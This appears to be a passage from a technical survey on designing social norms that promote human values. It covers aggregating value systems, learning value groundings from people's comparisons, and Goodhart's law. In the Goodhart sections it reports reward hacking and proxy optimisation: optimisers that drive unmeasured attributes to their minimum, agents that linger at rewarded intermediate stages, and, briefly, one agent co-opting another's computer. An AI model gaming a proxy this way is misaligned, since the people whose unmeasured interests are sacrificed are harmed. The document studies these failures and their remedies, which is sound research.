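*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes p = 1 as the utilitarian end of the range and p = ∞ as the egalitarian end. Suppose five people rate the importance of equality at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1:

| p | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the median) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 (the mean) | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
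| ∞ (midway between the extremes) | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

With p = 1, the dissenter has little influence, and the consensus would be the same if their answer were 0.7 instead of 0.1. With p = ∞, only the two extreme answers count, and the three in the middle have no effect. This also rewards exaggeration, since the dissenter could pull the consensus from 0.5 to 0.45 by claiming to give equality no importance. The egalitarian end thus protects whoever is furthest from the consensus, who is not necessarily the person worst off in the society.

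*Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, applied the method to two real data sets and found that the consensus changed with the ethical principle. *Finding our common moral values* (2025) noted that this was still the only method proposed for aggregating value systems, and argued that the right method depends on the problem.

A single consensus can also fail to represent anyone. If half the people rate equality at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the mean is 0.5, a rating nobody gave. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* therefore computes several agreements, one for each group of like-minded people, and Billhardt (2026) similarly uses clustering when learning a society's value systems. This works when groups can live under different norms, as separate mutual-aid groups can. But a country has one tax code, so its groups would still have to compromise.

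### Values without a common scale

All these rules except Pareto comparison assume that amounts of different values can be compared. Sierra and colleagues accept that consequentialism eventually needs this, but critics of the whole approach deny that it is possible. Suppose officials cannot say whether the system tuned for fairness is better than the one tuned for the minimum. Someone then finds a version of the second system that scores 0.75 on equality instead of 0.74. If the two original systems were equally good, this new version would be better than the first system. Yet the officials may still be unable to choose, which suggests that the original systems were not equally good and that no common scale ranks them.

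A defender can reply that the officials don't know their own priorities well enough. The defender can also argue that the officials have to set some tax rates, and that whatever they choose implies a trade-off they might as well state openly. But if two tax systems are incomparable, the officials may pick one only because they have to, and their choice may not imply any trade-off.

The weights do not always have to be precise. Among the four tax systems above, the one tuned for the product has the highest weighted sum whenever equality gets between about 31% and 82% of the weight. Two officials who disagree strongly about the relative importance of equality and fairness could therefore agree on the system. This result depends on how the designer scaled the two values, and in other cases the weights will need to be more precise.

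Officials who reject weights can set a separate limit for each value, such as a Gini index below 0.2 and at least 80% of evaders in the poorest group. Each limit uses the value's own measure, so officials don't have to decide how much equality a unit of fairness is worth. Judged by average scores, the systems tuned for the product and for the minimum both pass, with Gini indices of about 0.15 and 0.13, so officials have to choose between them on other grounds.

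## Learning the features from people's judgements

A designer who writes a grounding function by hand can easily get it wrong, as happened with the reversed formula for give and take in uHelp. The single mothers who used the app might not have written a better formula, but they could have compared the records of two months and said which was fairer. A program can search for a function that reproduces many such comparisons, and the designer can then use that function to score norms.

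### Value inference

In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divide learning what people value into three steps. *Identification* finds the values that matter in a given context, *estimation* finds how each person prioritises them, and *aggregation* combines the individual value systems into one for the society.

General lists of values are often too broad to identify which values matter in a specific context. Liscio et al. (2022) therefore developed Axies, a method for finding those values, and report that its results do not depend on who applies it. But ordinary people take part only passively, because a small group of experts draws the values from what people have written in debates.

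Questionnaires used for estimation tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers. Behaviour is better evidence, but it can be ambiguous. Someone who votes against a lockdown may care about freedom in general or only about keeping a shop open. Liscio and colleagues therefore want programs to use people's stated reasons as well as their actions, and to help people reflect on both.

They imagine a citizen called Amber who takes part in an online debate about COVID-19 rules. Her estimated value system differs sharply from the society's, so her software agent looks for the cause. The list of values may lack something she cares about, or the program may have misread her behaviour. The agent can then ask her why she voted for a particular proposal. This gives Amber a chance to correct the estimate, though she may really disagree with the majority.

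None of these steps establishes what a value means. A program could learn that Amber ranks fairness above freedom without learning which states are fair. To learn that, it must learn the grounding function itself, which overlapping groups of researchers try to do in two papers from 2026.

### Comparing two ways to fight a fire

For each value v, both papers define a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and add up these rewards along a path to get its alignment with v. The grounding therefore covers the states and actions along the whole path, not just the final state, and can distinguish an honest sale from a dishonest one. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues classify judgements of actions as deontological and judgements of sequences of decisions as consequentialist in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, but this kind of reward can express either.

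Both papers also use a simulated fire in a building. The firefighter has two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. Suppose the fire is moderate, one person is inside, and the firefighter has no equipment ready and knows little about the building. The simulation's own rewards give these totals for two possible paths:

| Path | Professionalism | Proximity |
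|---|---|---|
| Evacuate, then contain the fire in two steps | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.2 | 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Evacuate, then attack the fire in one step | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 |

Containing the fire scores higher on professionalism, and attacking it scores higher on proximity. Part of containment's lead in professionalism comes from its extra step, since every step adds to the total. A firefighter who weights professionalism by w and proximity by 1 - w prefers containment if w is above about 0.19.

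The program doesn't know these rewards and has to infer them from comparisons. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, which turns the alignments A of two paths into a number between 0 and 1:

p = exp(A(path 1)) / [exp(A(path 1)) + exp(A(path 2))]

In the example, p is about 0.79 for professionalism and about 0.43 for proximity. A neural network starts with arbitrary rewards, computes p for each pair, and adjusts the rewards until p is as close as possible to people's answers.

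Watching what experts do reveals too little, although it would be simpler. Suppose an expert always chooses action a over b and c. Any reward function that ranks a first fits this behaviour, including functions that rank b and c in the wrong order. A designer of norms also needs the correct order of b and c, because people under a norm often won't take the best action.

### How much better, or only which is better

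In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the experts say how much better one path is than another. Their answer for the fire would be 0.79, from which the program can calculate the difference in alignment, ln(0.79/0.21), or about 1.3. If a chain of comparisons links all the paths and the network fits those comparisons perfectly, the learned alignments differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect which path ranks higher.

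Few people could come up with the number 0.79, so the researchers suggest having them rate each path on a scale and calculating the number from the ratings. Ratings of 4 and 3, for example, give 0.73. The unit of the scale matters. If people rated professionalism from 1 to 5 but proximity from 1 to 10, the learned differences in proximity could be twice as large as they should be. A firefighter who cared equally about both values would then appear to care twice as much about professionalism.

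In the fire experiment, the program received 10,000 simulated comparisons per value. Using the rewards it learned, it correctly predicted preferences between new pairs of paths at least 98.7% of the time for every combination of weights tested. It was right every time in a second test, which involved choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network for sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

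The route test was much easier than it sounds, because the network's only inputs were fuel consumption, a comfort cost and travel time, and each of the three values was defined as one of these inputs. The program only had to match values to inputs. In general, learning replaces the formula that combines the measurements, but someone still has to decide what to measure.

### Weights that fit but mislead

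Once the program has learned what the values mean, it estimates each person's weights by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for weights under which the best behaviour would match the person's actual behaviour. For the fire, it recovered the weights to within 0.002. The researchers gave the program exact frequencies for each simulated agent's actions, which nobody would have for a real person.

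The estimated weights were less accurate on the road network because fast roads also use less fuel in that simulation. Different weights can explain the same choices when two values rise and fall together. One agent's actual weights were 0.67 for efficiency, 0.33 for comfort and 0 for sustainability. The program estimated 0.45, 0.41 and 0.15, yet predicted 95% of the agent's preferences.

The error could matter if a new norm or technology stopped the two values from rising and falling together. Suppose a new road is equally comfortable, saves one unit of time and reduces sustainability by four units. The agent would take it, since only the time counts. The estimated weights give 0.45 - 4 × 0.15 = -0.15, so the program would predict that the agent would not take it. A designer who wants to learn weights for use under new norms should include comparisons in which values that usually rise and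 fall together do not.

### Learning for a whole society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many people who share an understanding of the values but weight them differently. Each person compares pairs of paths and says which is better for each value and which they prefer overall. Each answer is 1 or 0, or 0.5 for a tie, so nobody has to say how much better one path is than the other.

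From these answers the program learns one *reward vector*, with a reward for each value, which represents the values' shared meaning. It also learns several sets of weights, one for each group of like-minded people, and a *policy* for each group, meaning a rule for choosing actions that suits the group's weights. The procedure is:

1. Fit the reward vector, the groups and their weights to a fixed set of comparisons.
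2. Act in the simulated world, following the current policy for one of the groups, and record the paths.
3. At regular intervals, show pairs of these new paths to a random selection of people.
4. Put each person in the group whose weights best reproduce their overall preferences, then adjust the weights and the reward vector to fit the answers.
5. Improve the policies for the new rewards and return to step 2.

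The program gives priority to fitting the judgements about each value. Otherwise it could distort the meaning of professionalism to explain the overall preferences slightly better. Step 3 is necessary because a better policy leads to paths that the original comparisons may not have covered.

### Four measures of fit

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues build their measures on *discordance*, the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. If Ana and the program compare 10 pairs for professionalism and order 2 of them differently, the discordance is 2/10 = 0.2.

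*Coherence* measures how well the learned meaning of a value fits people's judgements of that value. It is 1 minus the average discordance between the program's ranking and each person's. If Ben's ranking differs from the program's on 1 pair and Carla's differs on none, coherence is 1 - (0.2 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.9.

*Representativeness* is calculated in the same way from overall preferences, comparing each person's ranking with their group's. *Conciseness* is the smallest discordance between the rankings of any two groups. It is low if two groups want nearly the same thing, in which case a single group might represent both.

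Adding groups usually raises representativeness and lowers conciseness, so the program minimises

(1 - representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Suppose an extra group would raise representativeness from 0.90 to 0.92 but lower conciseness from 0.30 to 0.05. The result would fall slightly, from 0.077 to 0.076, so the program would prefer the extra group. The Ray–Turi index, the standard clustering measure that inspired this formula, divides by conciseness alone. It would rise from 0.33 to 1.6, so a program using it would reject the extra group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose their version partly to favour representativeness, so the number of groups reflects that choice as well as the people's opinions.

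### Firefighters and a car

They tested the method on the fire and on a simulated car that has to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumps (comfort). All the judgements came from simulated people (15 for the fire and 28 for the car) who agreed perfectly on what the values mean.

One baseline used only the fixed comparisons, without asking about new paths. The other, PbMORL, asked about new paths but did not look for groups, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced weights and matched people to them afterwards. The table shows averages over 10 runs on comparisons kept aside for testing. Hypervolume, used earlier to compare search algorithms, is here calculated from the true rewards of the groups' policies:

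| Test | Method | Representativeness | Coherence for each value | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Fixed comparisons | 0.92 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0 |
| Fire | PbMORL | 0.92 | 0.86, 0.92 | 31.4 |
| Fire | New method | 0.97 | 0.97, 0.95 | 38.8 |
| Car | Fixed comparisons | 0.77 | 0.78, 0.68, 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Car | PbMORL | 0.89 | 0.88, 0.75, 0.65 | 1.19 |
| Car | New method | 0.91 | 0.89, 0.88, 0.75 | 1.18 |

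A program that knew the true rewards reached a hypervolume of 40.5 for the fire and 1.23 for the car. The new method came close in both tests, although fewer than half of the policies for its fire groups were exactly optimal compromises. It usually found four groups for the fire, where there were five value systems, and four to six for the car, where there were 14.

In the first row, the program predicted 92% of people's overall preferences correctly, yet none of its policies had a positive total on both values. The learned rewards worked for the kinds of paths in the data but failed on the paths that the policies then produced. Scoring norms with a learned function carries the same risk, because a new norm also leads people onto paths unlike those in the data. A designer should therefore ask for fresh comparisons of paths simulated under the norms that score best.

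Comfort was the hardest value to learn. Its coherence of 0.75 means the program ordered a quarter of the pairs differently from the simulated people, whereas guessing would get about half wrong. Real people would probably be harder to fit, because they don't agree perfectly.

The method also requires a lot of work from the people it learns from. With the published settings for the fire, 11 people would each compare 300 pairs on each of 400 occasions, for a total of 1.32 million comparisons. Each of the 15 people would compare about 88,000 pairs and give three answers per pair. At ten seconds a pair, that would take about six weeks of full-time work. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say their method needs less intensive feedback than PbMORL because people answer only for their own priorities, but agree that real use requires fewer questions.

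Simulated judgements can also hide mistakes in the formulas behind them. The printed professionalism reward for evacuating someone is

1 - 0.2 × fire intensity - 0.1 × knowledge

where knowledge is 1 if the firefighter knows the building well and 0 otherwise. Good knowledge therefore makes an evacuation less professional. This contradicts the other 2026 paper, in which evacuation fits professionalism worst when the fire is intense and knowledge is poor. A program trained on this formula would learn the mistake and could still get a perfect coherence score. Real firefighters would probably have corrected it.

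The evidence from real data comes from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which tested an earlier version of the method on a data set of one-off decisions. Neither of the 2026 papers tests the method on real people's decisions over time.

### When people disagree about the meaning

The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example. The Barcelona study they cite is weak support for this assumption, since months of talks there left the meaning of at least one of the four values unsettled.

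A program can score high on coherence while failing a large minority. Suppose that, in mutual-aid groups, 60% of people think fairness means balanced give and take, 40% think it means an even workload, and the two readings order half of all pairs differently. A program that adopts the majority's reading matches all of the majority's answers but only half of the minority's, which is no better than chance. Its coherence is still 1 - 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, higher than the new method achieved for comfort.

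Putting the minority in its own group wouldn't solve this, because groups can differ only in their weights. The designer could treat the two readings as separate values, or learn a separate meaning for each group, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest for future work. Either way, the designer should report coherence for each group as well as the average.

### Weights that change with the situation

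Another assumption is that the weights are linear and stay the same in every situation. But a driver may care most about speed on a motorway and about emissions in a crowded district. A single set of weights would fall between the two and mispredict some choices in both places. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated people all had fixed linear weights. The paper on individual agents suggests learning different weights for different situations, which people could still inspect more easily than a neural network that combined the values freely.

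### Judging one value at a time

When people label for one value, they have to set their other values aside. Someone who prefers attacking the fire at once may be reluctant to admit that containing it is more professional. If people's overall preferences influence the labels, the program learns meanings that already include their priorities, and the weights then count those priorities again.

Answers may also change from day to day. Liscio, in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, proposes that people construct their value preferences at the moment of deciding. A designer can check whether answers change by showing people the same pairs twice. If people reverse one answer in ten, no fixed grounding can match more than 95% of the answers from the two rounds combined, because it must get one of the two answers wrong for every reversed pair.

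### Could a language model do the judging?

A language model could answer far more questions than any group of volunteers. Researchers already use programs to identify values in text. Liscio and colleagues describe a method that estimates people's value systems from their survey choices and their written reasons, and gives priority to the reasons. They doubt that such programs can work alone, because people often aren't aware of their own values and don't express them.

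Other work learns values to train the language models themselves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a method that learns a reward for each of several goals and weights the rewards for each new user, but it is unclear how it would identify groups of users. They also describe MAP (2025), by Xinran Wang and others, which states values as explicit constraints on a generative model. Finding out which constraints people want takes expensive rounds of questions, so MAP still depends on human answers.

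A designer who wants to use a language model to compare paths could test it with the same measures. Suppose two volunteers typically disagree on 12 pairs in 100 when judging fairness, and the model disagrees with a volunteer on 13. The model then looks about as reliable as another volunteer. With only 100 pairs, though, the standard error of its agreement rate is about 3.4 percentage points. Reducing it to about 1 point would take around 1,000 pairs.

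Different volunteers' mistakes partly cancel out, but if a model always leaves out night shifts, collecting more of its comparisons won't correct the error. The designer should therefore separately check the cases that people find hardest or most important.

A language model could also suggest features, for instance by finding that volunteers' explanations often mention night shifts. The designer could then add the number of night shifts to the program's inputs and retrain it. If coherence rises on human comparisons that neither version of the program was trained on, the suggestion was useful.

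## What goes wrong when norms are optimised for a proxy

A feature can agree with people's judgements in every state a designer has checked and still be a bad target. In the mutual-aid group, a month with few misplaced tasks is usually fairer to the volunteers than a month in which Ana does nearly everything. But a program that searches for the rule with the fewest misplaced tasks could choose one that discourages older members from asking for help, because a month with no tasks has no misplaced tasks. Comparing ordinary months would not have revealed this, because a search selects the states that score best on the feature, and those may be unlike any the designer had in mind.

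### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policy-makers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

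- *Regressional*: The proxy is the value plus some noise, so a very high score usually means a good state and lucky noise. If value and noise vary equally and both follow bell curves centred on zero, a state that scores 2 is worth only 1 on average.
- *Extremal*: The search reaches states where the old relationship no longer holds, such as the month without tasks. A wind gauge that reads too low in storms has the same problem, since it works well until the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
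- *Causal*: The proxy and the value rise and fall together, but changing the proxy does not change the value. Complaints in the bicycle market probably increase with the number of lies. A rule that makes complaining difficult would reduce the complaints and leave the lies.
- *Adversarial*: Other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

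Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failures unavoidable with any inexact measure, but these are also the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The team will be less skilled than its height suggests, but probably still better than a team picked at random. A coach who knows how loosely height predicts skill can correct for the difference. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they appear suddenly, often after the proxy has worked for a long time.

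### Sacrificing what the proxy leaves out

Suppose a community has 10 units of effort to divide between driving people to appointments (a) and keeping them company (b). Each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, so the true worth of a split is √a + √b. The designer can measure only the driving. The last column shows what happens if worth is ln a + ln b instead:

| Driving (a) | Company (b) | √a + √b | ln a + ln b |
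|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | -0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | -2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

If the community starts with 1 unit of driving, more driving makes it better off until the split is even, and each further unit makes it worse off. Anyone who studied only the states up to the even split would conclude that driving is a perfect guide to worth. With square roots the harm is limited, since worth never falls below 3.16, but with logarithms it has no bound, since every tenfold cut in company lowers worth by about another 2.3.

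*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about optimising a proxy. A person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

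A low level of an omitted attribute is not always a disaster, so the paper's main theorem adds the condition that, for every level of worth u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy ends at or below u, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it the result fails for some incomplete proxy.

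Their example is a program that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Each is measured as a number, and the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, their total is 16. As the program shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5, but it ends at 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the others at 0. The example illustrates the rise and fall but not the unlimited loss, because an attribute at -7 would use up as much of the limit as one at 7.

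### When the loss does not occur

The theorem's conditions often fail in practice, which helps designers. Attributes do not always compete. In the tax model, the norms chosen for fairness also raised equality through redistribution. An omitted attribute may also have a floor, as company does when worth is a sum of square roots.

Trade-offs may not get worse either. If worth were a + b, every split of the 10 units would be worth 10, and maximising driving would not reduce worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's *sensitivity*, the worth gained per unit of resource put into it. Over-optimisation becomes a danger when sensitivity falls as the attribute grows. This is common for things people value. For example, the tenth lift to a clinic in a week matters less than the first.

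Finally, the search may stop early. A community that starts with 1 unit of driving and stops at 8 is still better off than when it began, at 4.24 compared with 4.00.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict standard, under which a proxy is *unhackable* if no change that improves it can make the true result worse. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

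Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any one it includes. This rule of thumb can fail when the rooms differ in worth. If the attic is worth 4, the bedroom 5 and the kitchen 2, and the proxy omits only the kitchen, it ranks the bedroom alone, at 5, above the attic and kitchen together, which it scores as 4 although they are worth 6. A safer rule is that the omitted details together must be worth no more than the smallest difference between any two unequal proxy totals.

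Their main theorem is that if agents can adopt any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rates all policies equally. If there are only finitely many policies, there is always an unhackable proxy outside these two cases, provided the policies differ in more than one dimension. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this last condition as a correction to the original result. A designer who picks from a short list of norms is probably closer to the finite case than one who tunes a dozen tax parameters, but the theorem does not identify a safe proxy for either.

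Few useful proxies meet this standard, but a proxy that fails it won't necessarily cause harm. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others (2022), who deliberately optimised faulty proxies in nine settings and found that the true result got worse in five. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which counts a proxy as hacked only if optimising it gives a worse result than some base policy, such as typical human driving. For norms, the natural base policy is the rules already in force.

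How far a designer can safely optimise also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is true worth and ξ is an error independent of it. If both follow bell curves, average worth keeps rising as the designer selects higher scores. If worth is instead limited to a range from 0 to 1 and the error has a "thick tail", meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible, the highest scores come mostly from large errors. As selection gets stricter, average worth then rises at first but eventually falls back to its level with no selection.

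In such cases they suggest selecting at least about this share of candidates: √(1/ρ² - 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and worth. Even a correlation of 0.99 would justify going no narrower than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The genetic algorithm in the tax model can compare up to 50,000 systems and keeps one. Its candidates are not random draws, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but the search is far more selective than taking the top 1%.

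The assumption that a feature's error is independent of a state's worth is doubtful for norms, since the states in which a feature misleads are often the bad ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. With normal distributions, worth still grows in proportion to the score, at a rate equal to the covariance of worth and score divided by the variance of the score. But the correlation between worth and score among the top candidates shrinks to zero, so a designer who watched only that correlation would stop too early. In the paper's thick-tailed example, large errors go with low worth, and selecting for the score drives worth to its minimum.

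A proxy can also fail by rewarding a stage on the way to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a large reward at the goal but then takes a very long time to return. If the reward is 100 and the round trip takes 1,000 steps, the agent averages 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every step spent at an intermediate stage, the agent gets 50 times as much by staying there and never reaching the goal. A mutual-aid app that rewarded offers of help could similarly end up with members who keep making offers but do no tasks.

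### Norms that change the behaviour they rely on

The errors described so far come from the measure itself, but in a system of many agents, the people under a norm also react to it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy can't be trusted to predict the effects of another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more heavily an indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor.

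In the simulations in *The AI Economist*, high earners alternated between high and low incomes, which is an example of the first problem. As a real case of the second, Skalse and colleagues cite a report that some universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

People can also move the harm to where nobody measures it. If the bicycle platform counts lies in written messages, sellers can invent rival bidders over the phone instead. The count then falls even if buyers hear as many lies as before. This resembles the robot that sacrifices omitted attributes, except that here the sellers shift the harm and the search only favours norms that encourage them to do so.

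El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate what happens when a designer misjudges how people react. A program recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the program has already shown. The designer's simulation gives the user's own taste as much weight as 50 past recommendations, when in reality it carries as much weight as five. The formula for satisfaction is the same in both cases, so the designer is wrong only about how the user reacts.

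El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 settings for a recommendation program at random. Simulated and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that did best in the simulation scored only 986 for real satisfaction, less than 2% of the 56,539 that the best setting achieved. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling. It probably exaggerates the danger, because its formula gives 100,000 points for a perfect match and only about 100 for a recommendation off by 0.1, so a few near-perfect matches can determine which setting scores highest.

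### Several optimisers at once

A designer could predict how each agent reacts to a norm and still not foresee what the agents do together. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five kinds of failure that involve several agents.

In *accidental steering*, agents jointly push the system past a limit that none of them would have crossed alone. In Manheim's model, the shared outcome improves with the sum of the agents' contributions up to a threshold T, and beyond T the sum counts as a loss. Suppose four villages each fish their own bay, and the whole stock collapses if the total catch exceeds 10. When each village catches 2, the total is 8 and the stock survives. When each catches 3, the total is 12, the stock collapses, and the outcome falls from 8 to -12. A program that scored each village by its own catch would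 record an improvement in all four.

*Coordination failure* wastes resources even when agents have compatible goals. If several research groups compete for a fixed fund, they spend time on applications that they could have spent on research. In *adversarial optimisation*, one agent exploits another's predictable rule. For instance, power plant owners can time maintenance to move the prices an electricity market's algorithm calculates. Manheim says Enron did this legally.

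*Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding another agent false evidence, as sellers do with invented reviews, or hiding true evidence from it. In *goal co-option*, an agent gains control of the computer that another agent runs on, and can then alter the other agent's objective or output.

These are simple models illustrated with real examples, so they show what can happen but not how often. They suggest that a designer of norms should grade the state of the whole system as well as each agent's share, and protect the grading program and its data from the agents it grades.

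### Three errors in one score

When a norm turns out worse than its score promised, the designer needs to know why. Let S be the norm's average score over all the paths the simulation could produce, and R its average score over the paths that real agents would produce. The total error then splits into three parts:

score - true worth = (score - S) + (S - R) + (R - true worth)

Suppose the program scores a ban on lying at 0.92 for honesty, using the earlier formula 1 - 2L/100, where L is the number of lies. With unlimited simulated paths, the score would be 0.90, because the simulated sellers tell 5 lies on average. Real sellers tell 15 lies in writing, which gives a score of 0.70. They tell another 15 by phone, so the market's true honesty is 0.40.

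| Error | Size | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | 0.02 | Scoring the ban again on fresh simulated paths |
| Wrong model of behaviour | 0.20 | Counting written lies in the real market |
| Wrong feature | 0.30 | Asking buyers what sellers told them |

Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error, which is the smallest of the three errors here. Searching for high-scoring norms makes all three worse, because the search tends to select norms whose errors happen to raise their scores.

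The errors can also cancel. If real sellers had told no lies in writing and 5 by phone, the score would have been nearly right by coincidence, and it might be badly wrong for the next norm.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats a wrong model of behaviour as a separate problem. It calls a model of the world exploitable if one policy ranks above another under the model but below it in the true world. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, as they are with proxies. Restricting the choice to finitely many policies does not guarantee a useful model without reversals, although it does guarantee such a proxy. A weaker guarantee rules out serious reversals within a limited planning horizon.

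It also proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse it too. A designer therefore can't tell from a single bad ranking whether the feature or the behaviour model is at fault. Finding out takes separate checks, like those in the table.

### Remedies for each failure

Designers can best protect against a wrong feature by keeping a second one out of the search. They compute this *audit feature* for the winning norms and look for cases where the target rises and the audit feature falls. Peace could have served this purpose in the apple game, where it declined while efficiency and sustainability recovered. If designers keep rejecting norms until one passes the audit, the audit feature becomes a second target and no longer offers this protection. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies into one more robust score,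 but have not tested the idea. Combining them would also use up the features available for an audit.

Other remedies change which norm the search picks. The 10-unit example gives a rough comparison:

| Method | √a + √b | ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise driving alone | 3.16 | no lower limit |
| Reserve at least 2 units for company | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| Pick at random from the fifth of splits with the most driving (average) | 3.94 | 1.89 |
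| Allow a 20% chance that only company matters | 3.83 | 2.77 |
| Revise the target in small steps | 4.47 | 3.22 |

*Minimum levels* suit values that the designer knows about but can't weigh precisely. The search will usually push the protected attribute down to exactly the minimum, so the minimum has to be a level people could accept. Minimum levels also don't protect an attribute that nobody listed. The figures in the table are arithmetic and don't show how minimum levels would perform with real norms.

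*Limited optimisation* addresses extremal failures. A designer can stop at a score that is good enough, or use a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top-scoring share of candidates. In the example, this removes the risk of an unlimited loss. However, picking at random from all the splits would do better still, averaging 4.22 with square roots, because most of the splits the quantilizer picks from already have too much driving.

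*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theoretical support for limits. In its model, a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. If its capability is limited tightly enough, some proxy with much less information still improves on the present. This proves that a useful combination of limit and proxy exists, but a designer would still have to find it. Manheim points out that limits such as satisficing and quantilizers do not protect an agent from being exploited by others, or a system from failures caused by interaction. For example, four villages that each settled for a "good enough" catch of 3 would still destroy the stock.

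*Uncertainty over the grounding function* helps when the designer can't tell which of several features is right. The designer could give driving an 80% chance of being all that matters and company a 20% chance, then maximise the expected worth. With logarithms, the best split is 8 units of driving and 2 of company, because even a small chance of a very large loss affects the expected worth. With square roots, the split is about 9.4 to 0.6, which gives weaker protection. This method, too, works only for features the designer has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences to future work.

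The remedy they analyse most closely is *revision after deployment*. At regular intervals, the person chooses the attributes that currently matter most, and the robot optimises those until the next check. A community with 1 unit of driving and 9 of company would first ask for more driving, and would stop when it had 5 units of each. The checks must be frequent. If driving rose by 3 units between checks, worth would rise from 4.00 to 4.45 and then fall to 4.38, because the second step passes the even split.

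Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that worth improves at each step if the steps are small and the robot never reduces an omitted attribute without gaining something for the proxy. Without the second assumption, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off at once. They also prove that leaving all omitted attributes unchanged and regularly revising the target leads to the best possible state, provided that each new target pairs the attribute that matters most at the margin with the one that matters least. These results are theoretical, and keeping a long and partly unknown list of attributes unchanged is hard in practice.

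*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty proxy, and proves that optimising the repaired proxy produces a policy no worse than a chosen reference policy. For norms, the reference could again be the existing rules.

Revision also depends on someone noticing that things have got worse. A platform that checks only written messages will see no reason to revise its ban, even if sellers often lie by phone. At each review, it would have to ask some buyers whether sellers lied to them, and keep those answers out of the score.
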